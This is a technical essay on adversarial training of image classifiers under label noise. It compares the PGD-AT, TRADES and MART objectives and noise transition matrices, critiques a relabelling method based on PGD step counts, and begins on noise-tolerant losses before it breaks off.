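# Detecting and correcting mislabelled examples during adversarial training under symmetric and asymmetric label noise

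## Adversarial training, wrong labels and the two patterns of label noise

Adversarial training is a method for making an image classifier resistant to small changes that an attacker makes to an image to fool it. The classifier is usually a neural network that takes in pixel values and outputs a probability for each class on a fixed list. It learns from a training set in which every image is labelled with its class. Standard training adjusts the network's parameters step by step until it gives the labelled class a high probability on the unaltered images. A network trained this way can be highly accurate and still misclassify an image that differs from a familiar one by less than a person can see. An adversarial example is an image with a small, bounded change chosen to make the classifier err. Adversarial training generates these examples against the network as it learns and trains the network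 on them.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Understanding the Interaction of Adversarial Training with Noisy Labels* that earlier work on adversarial training implicitly assumed clean labels, an assumption that real datasets do not meet. A wrong label can affect adversarial training in two ways. It sets the answer that the network should learn, and in most versions of the method it also determines the direction in which the attack pushes the image. Researchers disagree about the remedy. Some search for the wrong labels and replace them, while others train with a loss that tolerates them, give the doubtful images a different role, or soften every label in the dataset. How well these remedies can work depends on how many labels are wrong and which classes replace the correct ones.

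### The min-max objective and the attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form, a minimisation wrapped round a maximisation:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its given label, $\theta$ the network's parameters and $\delta$ a perturbation from an allowed set $S$. The loss $L$ is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to $y$. The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the allowed perturbation with the highest loss. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts $\theta$ to make that highest loss small.

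For images, $S$ usually contains every perturbation that changes no pixel value by more than a limit $\varepsilon$. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, the customary limit is 8/255, or eight brightness levels out of 255 in each colour channel. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD):

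$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The attack starts from a random point near the image. Each step computes how changing each pixel would affect the loss, moves every pixel by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and then applies the projection $\Pi$, which pulls any pixel that has left the allowed range back to its edge. Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of 2/255, and ten steps of about that size have since become usual. Without the projection, ten such steps could move a pixel about 20/255 from its starting value, which can take it outside the allowed range. The attack requires a lot of computation because every step needs its own pass through the network.

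Consider what the formula does with a photograph of a dog that carries the label "cat". The attack raises the loss on "cat", so it pushes the image away from looking like a cat. If the network already sees a dog, the attack has succeeded before its first step, and further steps may well make the image more doglike to the network. The outer minimisation then demands the answer "cat" for exactly this image. (Zhu and colleagues turn the mismatch into a detector through the geometry value κ, the least number of PGD steps after which the prediction differs from the given label.)

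Natural accuracy is the share of unchanged test images that a trained classifier classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a specified attack. The wide network of Mądry and colleagues reached a natural accuracy of 95.2% on CIFAR-10 after standard training. After adversarial training, its natural accuracy was 87.3% and its robust accuracy was 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack.

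Robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it, so the attack needs to be reported with the figure. *Nrat* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a network adversarially trained on clean labels had 51.76% accuracy under 20-step PGD but 47.40% under AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks that needs no tuning and gives a more reliable figure. The paper also reports results for both the best and the last training epoch (one pass through the training set) because of robust overfitting, a fall in robust test accuracy late in training.

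### Three objectives and where the label enters

Most experiments with wrong labels start from one of three training objectives. Write $p(x)$ for the network's probabilities on an image, $p_y(x)$ for the probability of the given label, $x'$ for the adversarial version of $x$, and CE for cross-entropy. The simplest objective, PGD-AT, is the min-max recipe with nothing added:

$$\ell_{\text{PGD-AT}} = \mathrm{CE}(p(x'), y)$$

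Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started from a decomposition. Robust error equals natural error plus boundary error, where boundary error is the share of images that the classifier gets right but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of its decision boundary. Their objective, TRADES, accordingly has one part for each kind of error:

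$$\ell_{\text{TRADES}} = \mathrm{CE}(p(x), y) + \beta \max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

The cross-entropy term uses the unchanged image. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they differ more, so this consistency term penalises any difference between the predictions on $x$ and $x'$. The weight β sets how much the consistency term counts relative to the cross-entropy. When Zhang and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 26.53% to 50.64% and natural accuracy fell from 91.31% to 81.72%.

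Wrong labels do not enter the consistency term, because it contains no $y$. Zhang and colleagues give this as a reason why TRADES can also learn from unlabelled images. The attack inside TRADES does not use the label either, because it maximises the difference between two predictions. Even if a picture of a dog is mislabelled, the network still correctly learns from the consistency term that small changes to the picture should not change the answer.

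MART comes from Zou, Wang and colleagues, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*. They begin with the observation that an adversarial example is properly defined only for an image that the network classifies correctly to begin with, and they treat misclassified images differently:

$$\ell_{\text{MART}} = \mathrm{BCE}(p(x'), y) + \lambda\,\big(1 - p_y(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

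$$\mathrm{BCE}(p(x'), y) = \mathrm{CE}(p(x'), y) - \log\big(1 - \max_{k \neq y} p_k(x')\big)$$

Boosted cross-entropy (BCE) rewards a high probability for the given label and penalises the most probable other class. The factor $1 - p_y(x)$, which *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) writes out, gives the consistency term more weight when the network assigns a lower probability to the given label.

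This directs effort to the hard images when labels are clean, but it causes two problems when they are wrong. The strongest rival of a wrong label is often the true class, so the boost lowers the true class's probability. The weight is also close to its maximum on images where the network is right and the label is wrong. Chen and colleagues similarly object that, under label noise, what MART counts as a misclassification is often a correct answer.

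| Objective | Does the attack use the given label? | Parts of the loss that use it | Parts that do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | Yes | Cross-entropy on the adversarial image | None |
| TRADES | No | Cross-entropy on the unchanged image | Consistency term |
| MART | Yes | Boosted cross-entropy, weight of the consistency term | The divergence inside the consistency term |

### Label noise as a transition matrix

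The usual description of label noise is a table of probabilities. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) defines the transition matrix $T$ by

$$T_{ij} = p(\tilde{y} = j \mid y = i)$$

the probability that an image of true class $i$ carries the label $j$. Every row adds up to 1, and the diagonal entry $T_{ii}$ is the share of class $i$ that keeps its right label. If all classes are equally large, the overall noise rate is 1 minus the average of the diagonal. The description rests on a simplification: the chance of an error depends on the class of the image and on nothing else about it, so a blurred cat is no likelier to become a "dog" than a sharp one.

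Symmetric noise spreads the errors evenly. With $K$ classes and a noise rate η, *KNN-enhanced Deep Learning Against Noisy Labels* (2020) gives it as

$$T_{ii} = 1-\eta, \qquad T_{ij} = \frac{\eta}{K-1} \;\; (j \neq i)$$

Pair flipping sends all the errors of a class to a single other class, normally the next one in the numbering, with the last class wrapping round to the first:

$$T_{ii} = 1-\eta, \qquad T_{i,\,i+1} = \eta$$

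and every other entry is zero. Zhu and colleagues call it an extremely hard case of asymmetric noise, and describe the adjacent classes as ones that people easily confuse. On CIFAR-10 that holds only by accident. The numbering is alphabetical, so the rule turns cats into deer and trucks into airplanes.

Similar-class noise is meant to be more realistic. The common CIFAR-10 version relabels trucks as automobiles, birds as airplanes, deer as horses, cats as dogs and dogs as cats, each with probability η. These five classes have $T_{ii} = 1-\eta$ and one off-diagonal entry η, while the other five have $T_{ii} = 1$. Some labels are therefore more reliable than others. At η = 40%, 2,000 of the 5,000 training trucks are labelled "automobile", so 29% of the images with that label are mislabelled, while every image still labelled "truck" is a truck.

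Each of these matrices except the first is called "asymmetric" in at least one paper. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* uses the word for any noise whose probabilities depend on the class. According to *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024), nearly all papers with asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10 use the similar-class map, but one paper flips every class to the next. *A Simple yet Effective Baseline for Robust Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2019) uses the word in both senses, for flips to similar classes on CIFAR-10 and for circular flips on CIFAR-100, a companion dataset with 100 classes.

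Papers also differ in what they mean by a noise percentage. *Learning to Learn from Noisy Labeled Data* (2018) creates symmetric noise by replacing each label, with a given probability, with one drawn at random from all classes. With ten classes, about a tenth of the replacements match the true label, so a nominal 40% noise rate leaves 36% of the labels wrong. In *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (2024), Li and Zhu distinguish this variant from the one that excludes the true class. The gap between the nominal and actual rates is wider for the similar-class map. In *Sparse Double Descent* (2022), He, Xie and colleagues list this map with a single noise rate, but it changes labels in only half the classes, so a nominal 40% corrupts 20% of the training set.

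Chen and colleagues make all four exchanges two-way, which leaves only frogs and ships untouched. They introduce η as an overall rate, but their 40% is probably the rate within each affected class, which comes to 32% of all labels. If 40% of all labels were flipped, half the labels in each of the eight affected classes would be wrong. A network could then only guess between the two classes in a pair, such as truck and automobile, and its natural accuracy should not go much above 60%. Chen and colleagues report 79.29% for PGD-AT in this condition.

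| Noise on CIFAR-10 at a nominal 40% | Classes affected | Labels actually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, true class excluded | 10 | 40% |
| Symmetric, true class included | 10 | 36% |
| Pair flipping | 10 | 40% |
| Similar-class map, mostly one-way | 5 | 20% |
| Similar-class swaps, all two-way | 8 | 32% |

A dataset with "40% symmetric" noise can contain twice as many wrong labels as one with "40% asymmetric" noise, so a difference in results between them may reflect the number of errors as well as their pattern.

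### When the true label stops being the most common one

Symmetric noise and pair flipping differ considerably even at the same noise rate. In a training set with ten classes, 5,000 dogs and 40% of the labels wrong, 3,000 dogs keep the correct label under both patterns. Symmetric noise spreads the other 2,000 evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 222 each, so the correct label outnumbers any one wrong label by more than thirteen to one. Pair flipping gives all 2,000 the same wrong label, which reduces the ratio to three to two.

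A network that learns the most common label for each kind of image can still answer correctly as long as this lead exists. For symmetric noise the condition is that the true label's share exceeds the share of any single wrong one:

$$1-\eta > \frac{\eta}{K-1} \;\Longleftrightarrow\; (K-1)(1-\eta) > \eta \;\Longleftrightarrow\; \eta < \frac{K-1}{K}$$

Under symmetric noise with ten classes, the limit is 90%. At that rate each label has a share of one tenth whatever the image shows, so the labels carry no information. For pair flipping the condition is $1-\eta > \eta$, so the limit is 50% however many classes there are. Above that limit, most examples of a class carry the same wrong label, and a learner that follows the majority will systematically learn the wrong class.

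The same two limits appear as conditions in the theory of noise-tolerant losses. Chen and colleagues cite them as η < (K−1)/K for symmetric noise and, for asymmetric noise, as the requirement that within each class the right label be more frequent than any wrong one. These limits assume unlimited data. With 5,000 images per class and a network flexible enough to memorise the labels of single images, even when no general pattern in the data supports them, training can go wrong at much lower noise rates. The limits also explain why experiments use lower rates for pair flipping than for symmetric noise. *Co-teaching* (2018), a method for standard training, tests pair flipping at 45%, only five points below the limit for that kind of noise, while He and colleagues run symmetric noise at 80%.

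### Real errors, injected errors and clean tests

Chen and colleagues use the term inherent noise for label errors that are in the data before training begins. They distinguish it from the wrong labels that other work deliberately adds during adversarial training to improve robustness on a clean dataset. Li and Zhu collect estimates of the share of wrong labels in four datasets with inherent noise: about 8% in ANIMAL-10N, a set of easily confused animals, 18.4% in the food collection Food-101N, 20% in WebVision and 38.5% in Clothing1M. The labels in Clothing1M come from the text around pictures on shopping sites, and most were not checked by a person.

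Such datasets show that the problem is real, but nobody knows which labels are wrong for most of their images. Researchers therefore usually take a clean dataset and inject errors with a transition matrix. Chen and colleagues do this too, so their "inherent" noise is simulated. Injecting errors gives researchers full control over the noise rate and pattern, and a record of every changed label. It is less realistic, however, because people mislabel particular images, the ambiguous and badly framed ones, and a class-by-class matrix cannot represent that. CIFAR-10N is a compromise in which paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk relabelled the CIFAR-10 training images, so the errors are human and the original labels remain available for comparison.

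*Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) gives an idea of how much difference the simplification can make. It compares several kinds of noise in standard training on Fashion-MNIST, a ten-class set of clothing images. With 35% of the labels wrong, accuracy on clean test images was 89% for both symmetric and class-dependent noise, but 76% when the errors fell on images that resembled another class.

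The same experiment shows why researchers test on clean labels. On held-out images with the same label noise as the training set, the network trained with symmetric noise scored 58% and the one trained with image-dependent noise scored 83%, the reverse of their order on clean labels. When a test image is mislabelled, a network gains accuracy by repeating the error and loses it by predicting the right class. Even a perfect classifier would score only 60% on a test set with 40% of its labels wrong. All natural and robust accuracies in this field are therefore measured on correct labels, after training on data with some wrong labels.

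### Scoring a detector

A method that looks for wrong labels needs a score of its own, since a classifier may improve for other reasons. Two numbers are standard:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{wrong labels among those flagged}}{\text{all labels flagged}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{wrong labels flagged}}{\text{all wrong labels}}$$

Suppose 20,000 of 50,000 labels are wrong, and a detector flags 15,000, of which 12,000 are wrong. Its precision is 80% and its recall 60%. The 35,000 labels it passes still include 8,000 wrong ones, so the noise rate among them is 23%, down from 40%. The detector has also flagged 3,000 correct labels, and if the next step is to replace the flagged labels, each of those may become a new error. Precision should also be compared with the noise rate, because flagging labels at random would already give a precision of 40% here. *Co-teaching* reports a related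 measure called label precision, which is the share of correct labels among the examples the method keeps and would be 77% in this example. Calculating any of these scores requires the true labels, so almost all reported scores come from injected noise.

The best-known detector is the small-loss rule, which treats examples with a low loss as correctly labelled and those with a high loss as suspect. It relies on the fact that networks learn patterns shared by many images before they memorise exceptions, so for a while mislabelled examples have a higher loss. *Co-teaching* trains two networks at once, and each selects the small-loss examples from which the other learns. On MNIST's handwritten digits with 45% pair flipping, this gave a test accuracy of 87.63%, compared with 56.52% for standard training without selection. However, the rule needs a threshold, and Zhu and colleagues object that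 the right threshold changes with the rate and type of noise, neither of which is known for a real dataset.

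## First view: adversarial training exposes wrong labels, so find them and relabel

Zhu and colleagues make the main case for finding and correcting wrong labels during adversarial training. They argue that adversarial training is itself a partial correction because it naturally resists wrong labels, and that this resistance makes mislabelled images unusually easy to attack, which gives a way to find them. Before their work, researchers had mostly studied label noise and manipulated inputs separately. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020, later revised), a survey, describes using PGD steps to select examples as a new perspective on label noise.

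### The smoothing argument

Standard training fits the given label only at the image itself. A flexible network can therefore fit the label "cat" on a photograph of a dog by changing its prediction in a tiny region around that photograph, without changing its predictions for all other dogs. Zhu and colleagues call such a region a small cluster. Once it forms, the wrong label has a low loss, just as a correct label would.

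Adversarial training teaches the network to predict the given label throughout a box around the image, which contains every point the attack can reach. Each training step corrects the network at one point in the box, and over many epochs these corrections push it towards predicting the same label everywhere in the box.

Now suppose that many correctly labelled dogs surround the mislabelled one. Training on their adversarial examples pushes the network to predict "dog" in the regions around them, including the region that the pocket would have to occupy. Training on the mislabelled image pushes the network to predict "cat" throughout that image's own box, but there is only one such image. The total loss is lower if the network predicts "dog" everywhere, despite the high loss on that image, so the pocket does not form. The mislabelled image then lies either on the wrong side of the boundary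 for its label or so close to the boundary that one or two attack steps carry it across, which makes its geometry value κ low.

*A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) supports part of this view. It proves that, with enough training data, a classifier that fits every label in a set with uniform label noise must be vulnerable to attack. A classifier that is robust on new images must therefore have left some of the wrong labels unfitted. The theorem does not guarantee that adversarial training will find such a classifier.

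### Evidence from a toy set and from CIFAR-10

Zhu and colleagues first tried the idea on 23 random points in a unit square. Each point had one of two labels, and two of the points were mislabelled. Standard training of a small network produced a pocket around each mislabelled point. Under adversarial training with ε = 0.08, the pockets shrank with every PGD step added to the attack and disappeared at four steps.

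The steps in this experiment were 0.02 long, so a one-step attack moves a point by 0.02 and only a four-step attack can cover the full 0.08. The series therefore varies both the size of the box and the strength of the attack. This still fits the argument, since larger boxes overlap more of their neighbours. But the square is also crowded. Two boxes overlap if their centres are less than 0.16 apart in both directions, and with 23 random points each one has about two such neighbours on average. Real images are much further apart relative to ε, which matters for the argument.

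The second experiment used CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise at 20% and 40%, and ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network. Zhu and colleagues drew 100 random points from the box around each mislabelled image and measured the entropy of the network's predictions there:

$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k(x)\,\log p_k(x)$$

Entropy is zero when the network puts all its probability on one class and about 2.30 when it spreads it evenly over ten, so a pocket should show up as low entropy. During standard training, entropy around the mislabelled images fell quickly from epoch 60, when the schedule cut the learning rate for the second time, but it stayed high during adversarial training. The adversarially trained network also had higher entropy when Zhu and colleagues replaced the random points with the result of a one-step attack.

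This evidence is weaker than it looks. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 adversarially trained networks with ordinarily trained counterparts and found the adversarially trained ones less confident in both right and wrong predictions, even on unchanged images. We would therefore expect higher entropy around mislabelled images even if smoothing had no particular effect on wrong labels. Zhu and colleagues do not report the entropy around correctly labelled images in the same network, which would be the obvious control.

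Zhu and colleagues' third experiment includes this control. They tracked training accuracy separately for correctly and incorrectly labelled images. For a mislabelled image, "accuracy" means agreement with its wrong label, so lower is better. In standard training, accuracy is at first higher on the correctly labelled images, because the network learns the correct labels first. Accuracy on the mislabelled images then climbs steeply after epoch 60, and the two curves merge by epoch 100. In adversarial training, a large gap remains at epoch 100. They found this gap at every noise rate they tried, from 10% to 40%, under both symmetric noise and pair flipping. At 20% symmetric noise, they also found it in networks from ResNet-10 to ResNet-34. The gap was more pronounced on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

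Two details limit how useful this is to a detector. The gap is smaller on adversarial versions of the training images, presumably because the network also misclassifies many correctly labelled images under attack. The curve for wrong labels also still rises in adversarial training, only more slowly, so the network fits some of them, and a detector applied too late will miss those.

Accuracy on clean test images follows the same pattern. With noisy labels, it peaks and then declines under standard training, but shows no obvious decline under adversarial training. On MNIST, adversarial training did about as well as training without label noise. On CIFAR-10, wrong labels still reduced accuracy, and the reduction grew with the number of wrong labels. Zhu and colleagues take this remaining reduction as the reason to also deal with the wrong labels directly.

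### The relabelling algorithm

They call the resulting method a robust annotator, because its purpose is to train a network that can label new images even if someone has tampered with them. After an initial period of ordinary PGD-AT, training proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a batch of images with their labels.
2. For each image, compute κ for the given label and the loss ℓ on the unchanged image.
3. If κ is below a threshold $K$ and ℓ is above a threshold $L$, replace the label with the class that the network currently considers most probable for the unchanged image. Otherwise keep the label.
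4. Generate an adversarial example for each image, using the new label if there is one.
5. Update the network's parameters to reduce the loss on these adversarial examples.

Relabelling before the attack makes sense because a correction at step 3 then fixes the direction of the attack as well as the training label. The pseudocode does not write the new label back into the dataset, so the algorithm presumably repeats the decision each time an image comes up, and a bad correction in one epoch need not last.

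Selecting on low κ alone would flag too many examples. Zhu and colleagues observed that κ is also low for unusual but correctly labelled images, such as deer against a confusing background. Requiring a high loss as well should exclude those that the network classifies correctly.

In the reported experiment, $K$ was 2 and relabelling began after epoch 40 of 120. The threshold $L$ selected the 20% of images with the highest loss in each batch of 128, or about 25 images. The noise rate was also 20%, so the method used knowledge of the noise rate to set its threshold, which is the weakness that Zhu and colleagues see in loss-based selection.

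A further difficulty is that, given the definitions, the condition on κ has almost no effect on the labels. Take an image whose loss is above $L$. If the network's prediction differs from the given label, the attack has succeeded at step zero, so κ is 0 and the algorithm replaces the label. If the prediction agrees with the given label, κ is at least 1, but replacing the label with the prediction would change nothing. The only exceptions are borderline images that the small random shift at the start of PGD carries across the boundary. The algorithm as specified is therefore very nearly a loss-based relabelling rule, and its results cannot show that κ improves relabelling. The value κ could still make a difference if the algorithm dropped suspect images or gave them less weight instead of relabelling them.

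The number of PGD steps an image withstands, κ, could also help to decide which corrections to trust. In a separate experiment, Zhu and colleagues treated 2,000 CIFAR-10 test images as unlabelled and had an adversarially trained network label them. The more steps an image withstood, the likelier its predicted label was to be right. Most images withstood all ten steps, and their predicted labels were highly accurate, whereas predictions with κ from 0 to 6 were much less so. The relabelling algorithm computes κ only against the old label, to find suspect examples, and then uses the network's prediction as the new label, however fragile that prediction is.

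### The annotator test

Zhu and colleagues tested the robust annotator on CIFAR-10 test images of which a growing share, from none to all, had gone through a 20-step PGD attack. They compared four annotators, all with the same wide network:

| Annotator | Training | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Unchanged images | All correct |
| PGD-based, clean | Adversarial training | All correct |
| PGD-based, noisy | Adversarial training | 20% symmetric noise |
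| Robust annotator | Adversarial training with relabelling after epoch 40 | 20% symmetric noise |

The standard annotator was the most accurate when no images were attacked. Its accuracy fell sharply once more than about a fifth of the images were attacked, and its labels were worthless when all of them were. The robust annotator's accuracy fell far less, and it was still more accurate than the noisy PGD-based annotator when every image was attacked.

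The design contains less information than the four curves suggest. If a share $r$ of the images is attacked, an annotator's expected accuracy is

$$A(r) = (1-r)\,A_{\text{natural}} + r\,A_{\text{robust}}$$

which is a straight line between its natural accuracy and its robust accuracy. With the accuracies of Mądry and colleagues' wide network, and roughly zero for standard training under attack, adversarial training overtakes standard training at a share of about 15%. So the collapse of the standard annotator is the familiar weakness of standard training and has nothing to do with label noise.

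Of the two annotators trained on noisy labels, the robust one did better, which is evidence that relabelling can help. The size of the gain is less clear, because Zhu and colleagues give the results only as a plot. Their enlarged view of the region from 60% to 100% attacked images covers accuracies from 51% to 66%, so the adversarially trained annotators differ by some points, but not by tens of points. Zhu and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, so all the robust accuracies are probably somewhat too high.

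The annotator experiment is also the only test of relabelling in the paper, including the appendix. It covers only 20% symmetric noise, whereas the curves for training accuracy and κ also cover pair flipping and noise rates up to 40%. Zhu and colleagues did not compare the joint rule with rules that use only κ or only the loss. They also did not report precision or recall, so it is unknown how many of the roughly 10,000 wrong labels the algorithm found, how many correct labels it flagged, and how often the replacement was the true class.

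*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) observes that detection gets little attention because most papers measure the accuracy of the final classifier. Detection quality and classifier accuracy can differ considerably. *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of up to 58% over earlier methods in the precision of its label corrections, but only 6% in performance on the downstream task. Its method, Relabeler, does not involve adversarial training. Still, a gap that large means we cannot infer the quality of the corrections in the annotator experiment from its accuracy curve.

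### Does the argument have the neighbours it needs?

The smoothing argument assumes that correctly labelled neighbours outnumber mislabelled ones, which may not hold everywhere. Suppose annotators nearly always label one fluffy breed of dog as "cat". The close neighbours of each such picture then carry the same wrong label, their adversarial examples reinforce each other, and smoothing preserves the error. The few correctly labelled pictures of the breed have low κ and high loss, so the algorithm would wrongly relabel them as "cat".

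*FrameShield* (2025) describes a related problem in video anomaly detection, where an automatic method supplies approximate labels for training. It argues that adversarial training makes label noise more harmful than standard training does. The perturbations exaggerate the features that contradict a wrong label, the procedure that aggregates scores keeps selecting the same mislabelled instances, and training fails to converge. The setting is very different from CIFAR-10, and the aggregation step plays a large part in the failure, but adversarial training did not lessen the effect of wrong labels in this case.

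Zhu and colleagues have a partial reply. They claim only that a few incorrect examples *commonly* sit among many correct ones, and the noise in their experiments fits that description. Even at 40%, their highest noise rate, the correct label was still the most common one under both noise patterns, and the gap in training accuracy remained. The reply does not cover errors that cluster on similar images, which a class-by-class transition matrix cannot produce.

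The other objection is more serious because it concerns CIFAR-10 itself. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the distance from each training image to the nearest one with a different label, defining distance as the largest difference in any pixel value. With the original labels, the smallest distance was 0.212. With all labels assigned at random, so that about nine pairs in ten differed, the smallest was still 0.125 and the average was 0.476. Two boxes with ε = 0.031 overlap only if their centres are less than 0.062 apart, so the boxes of differently labelled CIFAR-10 images do not touch even when the labels are pure noise, whereas those in the toy square routinely overlap.

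Yang and colleagues also prove that whenever classes are separated in this way, some classifier gives every example its label throughout its box. They had correct labels in mind, but the proof works for any labels that satisfy the distance condition, including randomly assigned ones. A classifier could therefore fit every wrong label in CIFAR-10 robustly and still fit every correct one. It would do badly on new images, but the training objective covers only the training images. An image's nearest neighbours in pixel space may also belong to the wrong class. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) uses the term misalignment for cases where an image lies closer to an example of another class than to any of its own.

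Smoothing can be defended if "neighbours" means images with similar features. A network computes its answers from features that all images share, such as textures and outlines, rather than storing a separate answer for every box. Training on thousands of correctly labelled dogs gives the network features that stay doglike under attack, and a mislabelled dog has these features too. To answer "cat" throughout that dog's box, the network must learn an exception that also survives the attack, which is harder than learning an exception at a single point. That would explain why the gap in training accuracy appears on CIFAR-10 even though no boxes overlap there.

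This reply is plausible, but it changes the claim. On the toy set the pocket appears to have no room to form, whereas on real images it has room but the network is slow to form it. How slow will depend on the size of the network, the length of training and the training method. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cites experiments in which networks memorised adversarial examples with completely random labels, though whether training converged depended on the adversarial training algorithm. A detector that relies on smoothing has to run before the network fits the wrong labels, so the choice of epoch 40 in the annotator experiment, 20 epochs before the first learning-rate cut, may matter as much as either threshold.

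## Second view: do not search for wrong labels, use a loss that tolerates them

Chen and colleagues change the loss for every example and minimise it over the whole dataset, instead of looking for the wrong labels. Adversarial training already takes a lot of computation, and they consider methods that correct labels, or train several networks together, too complicated to add to it. Unlike relabelling, their approach needs no threshold or estimate of the noise rate, and it never replaces a correct label by mistake. However, the wrong labels stay in the dataset, so the approach depends on the loss cancelling their effect.

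### Why a constant sum cancels symmetric noise

Let $R(h)$ be the risk of a classifier $h$, meaning its expected loss with correct labels, and $R^{\eta}(h)$ its risk under symmetric noise. Averaging the loss over the labels that an image may carry gives

$$R^{\eta}(h) = \Big(1-\frac{\eta K}{K-1}\Big)R(h) + \frac{\eta}{K-1}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K} L(h(x),k)\Big]$$

The theory in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) requires the losses for all $K$ possible labels to add up to the same constant $C$, whatever the network predicts. Symmetric noise then only multiplies the risk by a fixed factor and adds a fixed amount. If the factor is positive, which requires a noise rate η < (K−1)/K, the classifier with the lowest risk on noisy labels also has the lowest risk on correct ones. With ten classes and 40% noise, the factor is 5/9.

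Mean absolute error (MAE) meets this condition. It adds up the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the one-hot label, which gives $2(1-p_y)$. Summed over all $K$ labels, this is always $2K-2$, or 18 for ten classes. For cross-entropy the sum is $-\sum_k \log p_k$, which is 23 if the network spreads its probability evenly and 62 if it gives one class 99.1% and each of the others 0.1%. Under noise, cross-entropy therefore contains an extra penalty on confident predictions.

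That penalty alone would not make the network choose wrong classes. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, cross-entropy under 40% symmetric noise is lowest when the network gives the true class a probability of 60% and each other class about 4%, so the true class is still the most probable. In practice, the more important difference is the size of each loss's gradient when the network gives the example's label a low probability. The derivative with respect to the network's score for the given label is $-(1-p_y)$ for cross-entropy and $-2p_y(1-p_y)$ for MAE. For a mislabelled image with $p_y = 0.01$, the derivatives are about −0.99 and −0.02. Cross-entropy therefore keeps pushing $p_y$ up until the network has memorised the wrong label, whereas MAE has almost no effect on it.

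But MAE also gives almost no weight to correctly labelled images that the network has not learned yet. The 2017 paper warned that training with MAE would be slow. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) reports that standard training on CIFAR-100 with correct labels reached 77.25% accuracy with cross-entropy and 16.74% with MAE.

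### Asymmetric noise needs more, and adversarial examples may not provide it

For asymmetric noise, the transition matrix $T$ replaces the single rate. The constant sum allows us to write the noisy risk as

$$R^{T}(h) = \mathbb{E}\Big[T_{yy}\,C - \sum_{k\neq y}(T_{yy}-T_{yk})\,L(h(x),k)\Big]$$

If the right label is more frequent than any single wrong one, every bracket $T_{yy}-T_{yk}$ is positive, and the noisy risk falls as the losses for the wrong labels rise. Two further conditions complete the argument. No loss may exceed $C/(K-1)$, and the best classifier must have zero risk on correct labels. For that classifier the loss on the right label is zero, so the other $K-1$ losses add up to $C$ and each is at its maximum. No other classifier can then have a lower noisy risk. If even the best classifier makes errors, the argument fails, because the brackets weight some wrong labels more than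 others and the noisy risk may favour a different compromise. (The proof that Chen and colleagues print spreads each class's errors evenly over the other classes, so it does not cover swaps such as truck and automobile.)

Chen and colleagues argue that adversarial examples may violate both conditions. An attack raises the loss, possibly above the limit. Zero risk would mean perfect accuracy under attack, but they say the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is below 70%. They conclude that a tolerant loss stays tolerant on adversarial examples under symmetric noise but may not under asymmetric noise.

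The objection about zero risk holds, because the proof needs a network that is perfect under attack and no known network is. The objection about the limit does not apply to MAE, since $2(1-p_k)$ cannot exceed 2 for any image, and $C/(K-1)$ is exactly 2.

Their reassurance about symmetric noise is too quick for objectives such as PGD-AT, whose attack uses the given label. Each possible label then leads to a different adversarial image, and the sum over labels becomes

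$$\sum_{k}\max_{\delta} 2\big(1-p_k(x+\delta)\big) = 2K - 2\sum_k \min_{\delta} p_k(x+\delta)$$

This equals $2K-2$ if the attack cannot change the predictions and rises towards $2K$ if it can push each probability to zero. The theorem requires a constant, but noise instead adds a penalty on sensitivity to perturbations. The penalty may be harmless or even useful, but the guarantee no longer applies.

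TRADES avoids this problem because its label term uses the unchanged image, which is why Chen and colleagues start from it. Symmetric noise still multiplies the label term by $1-\eta K/(K-1)$ and leaves the consistency term unchanged, which has the same effect as raising the weight β. A β of 6 acts like 7.7 at 20% noise and like 10.8 at 40%. Since a higher β lowers natural accuracy, we should expect natural accuracy to drop somewhat even with a perfectly tolerant loss.

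### The NRAT objective

Noisy-Robust Adversarial Training (NRAT) replaces both terms of TRADES. Its label term is the sum of two tolerant losses, normalised cross-entropy (NCE) and reverse cross-entropy (RCE):

$$\mathrm{NCE} = \frac{\log p_y(x)}{\sum_k \log p_k(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{RCE} = -\sum_k p_k(x)\log q_k$$

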